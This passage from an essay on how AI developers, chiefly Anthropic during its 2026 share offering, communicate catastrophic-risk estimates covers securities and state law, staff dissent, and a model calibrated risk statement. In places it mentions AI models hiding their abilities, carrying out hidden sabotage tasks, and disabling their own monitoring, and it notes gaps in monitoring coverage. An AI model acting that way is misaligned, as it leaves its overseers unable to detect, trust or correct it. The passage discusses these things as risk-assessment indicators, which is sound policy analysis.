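| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | The same admission | "We have met this threshold" |

The company based the last statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. One day earlier, it had published a system card saying it didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts speed-ups that Anthropic expects as well as those it observes. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how large a speed-up it expected or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

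Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who follow the company's safety publications but don't read share prospectuses could therefore have missed one of its most important safety statements of the year. The filings also provide a rough record of revisions, since each version is dated and remains public. Readers can compare the versions line by line, though Anthropic didn't have to explain each change.

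By 17 November, Anthropic and some existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of $58 billion to $64 billion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If investors' reaction lowered the price by 1%, the sellers would lose about $600 million. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to soften its wording, but the wording became more alarming over those two weeks.

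OpenAI's prospectus would be the natural comparison. In June, Axios expected the prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic set its IPO price (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), and in September Semafor named two law firms working on OpenAI's listing (*How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). The main things to check would be whether OpenAI mentions extinction and whether it reports what its own staff believe.

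### What the law requires

Four sets of rules affect how a developer can word a statement about catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Status | Effect on wording |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Lets the attorney general sue large developers over false statements or missing reports |
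| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk |
| US securities law | Long in force | Lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in a share prospectus |

SB 53's ban exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong should be safe. The ban applies to what a developer says about its own models, so Amodei's 25% estimate, which concerned AI in general, probably falls outside it. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary safety policy, but a misleading rating in a voluntary risk report would still be a statement about catastrophic risk.

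Proving that a rating such as "low" is misleading would be difficult. Suppose a company privately estimated a risk at 10% and called it "low" in public. Its lawyers could cite the experiment in which people took "the likelihood is low" to mean 18% on average, and argue that the public had, if anything, overestimated the danger.

The EU code comes closest to requiring a probability, but companies can instead give a score, a matrix or a phrase such as "unlikely". They must send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, so regulators may see an estimate that the public does not.

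The test in securities law is whether a fact is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Extinction would be material even at a very low probability, but the rules on risk factors don't require a company to state its probability estimate.

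Publicly traded companies have some legal protection when their forecasts prove wrong, provided they label them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings when it created this protection in 1995, so Anthropic was making its forecasts about future models at an unusually risky time. Courts have also let investors sue companies for warning that something "may" happen when it already had, as a federal appeals court did in a 2021 case against Google's parent company. That legal pressure may explain why Anthropic changed "may not identify" to an admission about the past, which made the statement more informative.

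### Whether lawyers prefer words to numbers

Legal exposure gives a company reasons to choose vague words over numbers. A number is easier to contradict. If Anthropic had written "below 1%" in its prospectus, investors' lawyers could have cited Hubinger's "more than 10%" against it, even though the two figures might cover different systems. If a disaster happened, victims could also use a written estimate of 10% to show that the company had foreseen it. The phrase "could pose existential risks" is compatible with both figures and with almost any other estimate.

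Securities law gives companies some room to publish uncertain estimates. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share prospectus isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong. The company can be liable if it didn't believe the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for it that would make a reasonable investor see it differently. A probability for an event that has never happened is an opinion of this kind. A company that says it has low confidence in its estimate and plainly explains how it reached it is doing much of what the court required.

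An even safer option for a company whose staff disagree is to publish the spread of their estimates. Readers may ask who "we" are in "We estimate 5%", but "our 40 safety researchers gave estimates from 0.1% to 30%, with a median of 5%" is a statement of fact that the company can prove with the survey results. Anthropic gave no likelihood for the loss of human control over civilisation because its staff had no consensus, but that reason would not rule out publishing a survey like this.

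Anthropic has also published numerical ranges for new biological weapons, so fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why it gives none for misalignment. It also has more legal freedom than most companies. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors could therefore defend publishing an estimate that lowered the share price.

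### Whether people believe the companies

Pollsters more often ask whether people trust AI companies to behave well than whether they believe what those companies say about risk. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The AI experts Pew surveyed were almost as doubtful.

People who distrust a developer may misread its risk estimate in either direction. Someone who thinks warnings are advertising will assume the real risk is lower than stated, and someone who suspects a cover-up will assume it is higher. If the developer says 10%, the first person may believe it is 1% and the second 40%. The developer can't correct both by choosing different words, so it needs someone they would both trust more to check the estimate.

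### Outside review and staff dissent

Several outsiders with money at stake already check a share prospectus. Rijo counts 22 underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, and investors can sue them as well as the company if the document is misleading. The banks therefore have a strong reason to make sure that no serious risk is missing, but little reason to care whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, as long as the warning is there.

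The arrangement is looser for risk reports. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "aims" for independent outside review, and it publishes the reports with some redactions. METR's experience shows that such a review is valuable because a reviewer who sees both the private and the public version can say whether the public one is milder. This is the most direct test of softening, but it works only if the company can't stop the reviewer from disclosing the result.

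Staff who can speak freely are another check on what a developer says. Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI pointed out that if the company underplayed the risk, Hubinger, a serving head of alignment research, would be on record contradicting it. His posts therefore made a reassuring prospectus riskier for Anthropic, but they also gave the company a reason to wish he hadn't posted them. Semafor's spoof list of risk factors for an AI company included letting employees "freely post on social media platforms".

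California's whistleblower rules cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so Hubinger would probably qualify, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not. The rules protect reports to authorities or within the company, but not posts on X. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for broader protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to let staff raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.

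### Personal and company estimates

When staff can speak freely, the public may mistake one employee's view for the company's. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Hubinger had given "a personal estimate, not a company forecast", but it also called him a "serving executive", which makes the figure sound official. Anthropic had not yet responded, so his was the only number from the company that anyone could quote. When Anthropic did respond, it described its safeguards but did not address his estimate.

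Labelling a post "my own view" helps a little, though reporters can drop the label, as PBS did. A company could do more by publishing its own estimate, or a statement that it has none, next to the range of its staff's views. The US Federal Reserve does something similar with interest rates. Its committee issues a joint statement, and four times a year it publishes each member's forecast as an anonymous dot on a chart. Readers can see both the official position and the disagreement behind it without anyone having to resign or post on social media to reveal it.

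Anonymous estimates would not replace signed statements. Hubinger's figure attracted attention because of his job, and a reader who saw one anonymous 10% estimate among forty wouldn't know it came from the person leading the work on the problem. A company could partly solve this by grouping the estimates by team, so the public could see whether the people who study the danger most closely are more worried than the people who sell the product.

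## What a calibrated and revisable public statement would contain

A developer that publishes its staff's estimates still has to decide what to say in its own name. The statement below is for an imaginary company, and all its numbers are invented. An asterisk marks each line that rests on argument or past cases rather than on an experiment with members of the public.

| Line | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
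| Event | "People permanently lose control of AI: systems act outside human direction, and nobody can regain control. We have not counted a gradual, voluntary handover of decisions." | Volunteers seemed to read the same probability word differently when the event was vague |
| Time window* | "By 31 December 2036." | Reporters confused "the next decade" with "the end of the decade" |
| Conditions* | "This assumes no new government limits on training AI. If the leading countries enforce limits from 2028, our estimate is 2%." | A single figure doesn't show whether rules would help |
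| Likelihood | "5% (range 1% to 15%), a small probability." | More people understand a probability word with a number beside it, and a range costs less trust when it has a central figure |
| Confidence | "Low. Nothing like this has happened before, and our tests could miss a model that hides its abilities." | A vague caveat lowered trust, while scientists who admitted specific limitations gained it |
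| Spread of views | "Forty of our safety researchers gave estimates from 0.1% to 30%, with a median of 5%. They agree that the evidence is weak." | People trusted experts who agreed that a matter was uncertain more than experts who contradicted one another |
| Comparison | "The chance of tossing four heads in a row is about 6%." | People judge a risk better beside others, and coins don't suggest that the risk is acceptable |
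| Present models* | "The 5% covers future systems from every developer. For the models we run today, the chance is between 1 and 100 in 100,000 (medium confidence)." | Hubinger made this distinction in a separate post, which got much less attention |
| Next review* | "By 30 June 2027." | Dated updates let people follow the asteroid estimate as it rose and fell |
| What would change it* | "We would raise the estimate to about 10% if a model disabled its own monitoring in ordinary use." | The European Space Agency explained in advance how its estimate was likely to move |

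Even the lines without an asterisk rely on experiments about other subjects, such as floods, unemployment and medicine. Nobody has tested the whole statement on the public, and people might misunderstand it or not finish it even if each of the ten lines is good on its own.

The word "small" is the most doubtful choice. Of the four phrases Juanchich and colleagues compared, "a small probability" came closest to prompting equal numbers of reasons for and against the event. But a reader may consider a 5% chance of permanently losing control enormous, and calling it small could sound like an attempt to play it down. If a trial showed that the word reassured people more than the number did, the company should drop the word.

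Some lines of such a statement have precedents. Bowman and colleagues published Anthropic's first sabotage report with an internal review and an outside one, so readers could see where informed people disagreed. The line on future systems has only been requested. Anthropic's August report covers present models, and Mowshowitz thought it would be good for such a report to project the risk from later ones too.

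### Where the 5% comes from

The imaginary team divides the route to disaster into three steps. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2036, someone builds AI that could overpower human control | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Such a system tries to escape human control | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| People fail to stop it and never regain control | 20% | 35% | 60% |
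| All three | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.6% |

The conditional estimate of 2% comes from the same table. The team thinks enforced limits would lower the first step from 70% to 30%, and 30% × 20% × 35% is 2.1%.

For each step, the team sees a 5% chance that better evidence would move its estimate below the range and a 5% chance that it would move it above. Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 0.5%, and multiplying the three highest gives about 22%, but that range is probably too wide. The overall estimate reaches 22% only if the team has put all three steps far too low. If its errors in the three steps are unrelated, the chance that all three belong above their ranges is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. A standard approximation, which treats the uncertainty about each step as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gives an overall range of about 1% to 11%.

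The errors may well be related, though. If models hide their intentions better than the team believes, its tests will have missed some that would try to escape, and people will also find it harder to stop them. The second and third figures would then both be too low. If those two errors always went together, the range would be about 0.7% to 17%. The team expects them to be only partly related, so it publishes 1% to 15%.

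A journalist given only the range might average 0.5% and 22% and report about 11%, more than twice the team's best estimate. The best estimate shouldn't appear alone either. Someone who hears only "5%" can't tell that 1% or 15% would hardly surprise the team, or that most of the doubt is about the second step, where the highest figure is eight times the lowest. Research on whether advanced models would try to escape would therefore narrow the estimate more than better forecasts of when those models will arrive.

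### What would change the estimate

If a company names in advance the observations that would move its estimate, it will find them harder to explain away later. The best existing list is in Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which pairs 13 claims behind the rating with events that would undermine them. Several of these have exact thresholds:

- a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out hidden harmful tasks
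- fewer than 25 technical staff with any meaningful view of a model's behaviour in a sensitive setting
- a new model with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last one.

Two months later, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview included a section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment", but its single paragraph named no specific observations. The company wrote only that it would probably redo its analysis for new training runs that might change the result. This was a step backwards, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than earlier models, so the public needed a list more.

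Even the February list gives only the conditions under which Anthropic's argument would stop applying, not how far the rating would then move. The imaginary company publishes both, with one indicator for each of its three steps.

| Resolvable indicator | Company's forecast | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2027, METR reports that a model can complete software tasks that take an expert 40 hours, with 80% reliability | 60% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
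| By 31 December 2027, a developer or government institute reports that a model disabled its own monitoring in ordinary use | 15% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| By 30 June 2028, outside testers report that monitoring at three leading developers catches at least 95% of planted sabotage attempts across all internal use | 25% | 3.2% | 5.5% |

In each row, the two possible estimates average 4.9% when weighted by their chances, as they must if the team is consistent. In the second row, for example, (0.15 × 9.8%) + (0.85 × 4.0%) is 4.9%. The table also shows which news matters most. Learning that a model had disabled its monitoring would double the estimate, while a longer task record would barely change it.

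The third indicator includes the words "across all internal use" because a company could truthfully report excellent detection while leaving most activity unmonitored. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said that its automated supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. But for most staff, the company stated only that the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands, though each check also covered earlier actions. The indicators need other conditions too. For example, the company should say at the start that it will cancel the first forecast if METR stops publishing that measure.

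Suppose the first event happens and the other two don't. The company's Brier scores are (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625, which average about 0.08. Someone who said 50% every time would average 0.25. If all three results were reversed, the company would average about 0.55, and the public could reasonably ask what the company had misunderstood.

Three results are too few to show whether a company is well calibrated. If it published ten such forecasts a year, people could start to check after about five years. Even a good record would not prove that 5% is right.

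### The revision log

The imaginary company's log after its first nine months has two entries.

| Date | Likelihood | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2027 | Stays at 5% (1% to 15%) | Low → very low | Reviewers found that our figure for the third step relied on one small experiment. The error could go either way. |
| 20 September 2027 | 5% → 10% (2% to 30%) | Stays at very low | A developer reported that a model had disabled its own monitoring in ordinary use. This is new evidence about the same event, and our method has not changed. |

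Anthropic's August ratings show why likelihood and confidence need separate columns. The ratings for automated R&D and misalignment both rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to an article on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic also said it was less confident about automated R&D because its tests had begun to "saturate". Anthropic later said it had changed the misalignment rating because its uncertainty had increased. A log like this one would have required the company to record whether each likelihood estimate had changed.

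A company shouldn't use the confidence column to avoid raising an estimate. The April entry doesn't change the likelihood because the experiment could have been wrong in either direction. But saturated tests can miss an increase in ability and can't falsely show one, so they gave Anthropic some reason to raise its rating for automated R&D as well as lower its confidence.

Anthropic already keeps changelogs, but each covers a single document, so a reader who wants to follow the estimate from one report to the next has to collect the reports and compare them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows that the mix-up of "low" and "very low" went uncorrected for sixteen days. If the summary had printed a numerical range beside the word, someone might have noticed the mismatch sooner.

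The log also needs fixed review dates, such as 30 June 2027, so that nobody can dispute when a review is due. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis within 30 days of the company determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The second rule is useful in an emergency, but the company decides when the 30 days begin. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses Anthropic of missing a similar deadline, and part of the argument is about when the model counted as publicly deployed.

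### Two sentences for an interview

Most people will never read ten lines, so a spokesperson needs a version that takes less than twenty seconds. A first attempt might be:

> We estimate a 5% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by the end of 2036 if governments set no new limits on training it. We have low confidence in that figure, and it doesn't apply to the models you can use today.

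The first sentence is sound, but an editor could do a lot of damage with the second. "Low confidence" could turn into a headline saying that the company has low confidence in its ability to control AI. The final clause could become "Today's AI is safe, says developer". A better version puts the future systems in the first sentence and avoids phrases that change their meaning when someone quotes them alone:

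> We estimate a 5% chance that people will permanently lose control of future AI systems by the end of 2036 if governments set no new limits on training them. This is our rough judgement, not a measurement, and our range is 1% to 15%.

The coverage of Hubinger's post suggests which edits to expect. CBS News, for example, left the time window out of its headline.

| Edit | What the audience hears | Effect |
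|---|---|---|
| Cut the second sentence | A 5% chance by the end of 2036 without new limits | Accurate, but sounds more certain than it is |
| Cut the date | A 5% chance at some point | A much weaker claim |
| Cut the condition | A 5% chance whatever governments do | Wrong, because the estimate with enforced limits is 2% |
| Quote only the upper limit | "Up to 15%" | Literally true but misleading |
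| Change "lose control" to "kill all humans" | A 5% chance of extinction | False |

This version prevents two of the mistakes from September 2026. "We" and "the company's" show whose estimate it is, and a reporter can't easily mistake "the end of 2036" for the end of the decade. No wording can stop someone from applying the estimate to a different event, so the spokesperson should have a short correction ready, such as "We have not estimated the chance of extinction."

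Nobody has tested these sentences on journalists. The company could ask thirty journalists to write a headline from the interview, then show each headline to people who have not seen the interview. If those people misstate the event, date or number, the company can rewrite the sentences before using them.

### Words, one number or no estimate

| Option | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words only, such as "the risk is low" | Short, and staff can agree on it | People took "the likelihood is low" to mean 18% on average, and the company may mean 0.1% |
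| One number, such as "5%" | Gives the rough size of the risk, and people can compare it with other estimates | Looks like a measurement, and hides the range and the weak evidence |
| No estimate | Avoids stating a number the company can't defend | Leaves other people to supply the number |
| The full statement | Gives both the size of the risk and the reasons to doubt it | Long, and untested as a whole |

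On 5 October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were unable to tell the New York City Council how big the risk from AI was, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Former insiders gave the council estimates instead. Jacob Coxon said that on the current path people were more likely than not to lose control of AI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI takes over human civilisation at about a third. Both estimates appear in a Chinese-language account of the hearing by 高, in *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, which gives no time window for either.

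The companies may have had no agreed figure. But their silence left the council with two high estimates from former employees of the industry's largest laboratories, and no way to learn whether current staff agreed.

If a company has time for only a few words, one probability, with the event and date it refers to, is better than "low". Listeners may trust the number too much, but they can argue about it and will notice if it doubles. The company can also correct a false impression of precision by adding a range. Listeners will interpret "low" as different numbers, and the company can do little to correct that.

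### False precision, alarm, gaming and lawsuits

The objection that such numbers are falsely precise has some support from people who have tried to produce them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) considered seven parts of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. If the parts are independent and the argument needs all of them, a developer must be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the whole. Barrett and colleagues thought such high confidence would be very hard to justify, especially about future events.

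That is a strong argument against claiming near-certainty that a model is safe. It is weaker against a 5% estimate with a range from 1% to 15%, which is openly imprecise. Barrett and his co-authors also found that working out the numbers can improve the argument behind them, because people have to look for its weak points. In the three-step example, the team learned that the second step mattered most. Readers may still take the figure for a measurement after the company has called it a rough judgement. If an experiment showed that most of them do, Gold would be right that insiders should explain the danger and leave out the percentage.

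Some people will find a 5% chance of permanently losing control frightening. If the company believes its estimate, some fear is reasonable, and L'Aquila shows what can happen when officials make calming people their goal. The number could also reassure people who had imagined something worse, such as those who take "low" to mean 18% or "could kill us all" to mean an even chance. The conditional estimate may help as well, since people who learn that enforced limits would cut the risk from 5% to 2% can ask their governments for those limits. None of this has been tried with AI, so a company should measure people's worry, as well as their understanding, before it publishes.

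Gaming is a harder problem because the company writes its own statement. Risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting", as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research group's analysis of the company's safety policy, points out. METR concluded that Anthropic's February section on automated R&D did not adequately support its rating of "very low". A company that publishes numbers could also manipulate them in ways that are difficult to spot:

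- It could add steps. Two more steps with a 50% chance each would cut the 5% to about 1.2%, even if the old steps already allowed for them.
- It could choose easy indicators. Ten forecasts of 99% for events that were bound to happen would give a superb Brier score of 0.0001.
- It could widen its range until almost no evidence would count against it.
- It could survey only the teams that worry least.

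Outsiders can limit each of these. An independent group could collect the staff estimates, choose some of the indicators and forecast the same events itself. The developer would then look good only if it forecast better than the outsiders on the same questions, however easy those were. Reviewers could also compare the range with the developer's decisions. A developer should have to explain itself if it says the risk might be 15% but plans as if it were 1%.

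A company preparing to sell shares has already disclosed much of the danger. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). After a disaster, lawyers could use that warning against the company even if it had never published a risk estimate. Publishing an estimate of 5% would add most to the legal risk if emails showed that executives privately believed the risk was 30%.

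The law already favours honest estimates with a reasonable basis. Lawmakers could go further by extending the protection that public companies have for ordinary forecasts to estimates of catastrophic risk, including those in a share prospectus. To qualify, a company would have to publish its reasons and a revision log. A company that described the risk only as "low" would get no protection, so its lawyers would have a reason to prefer the fuller statement.
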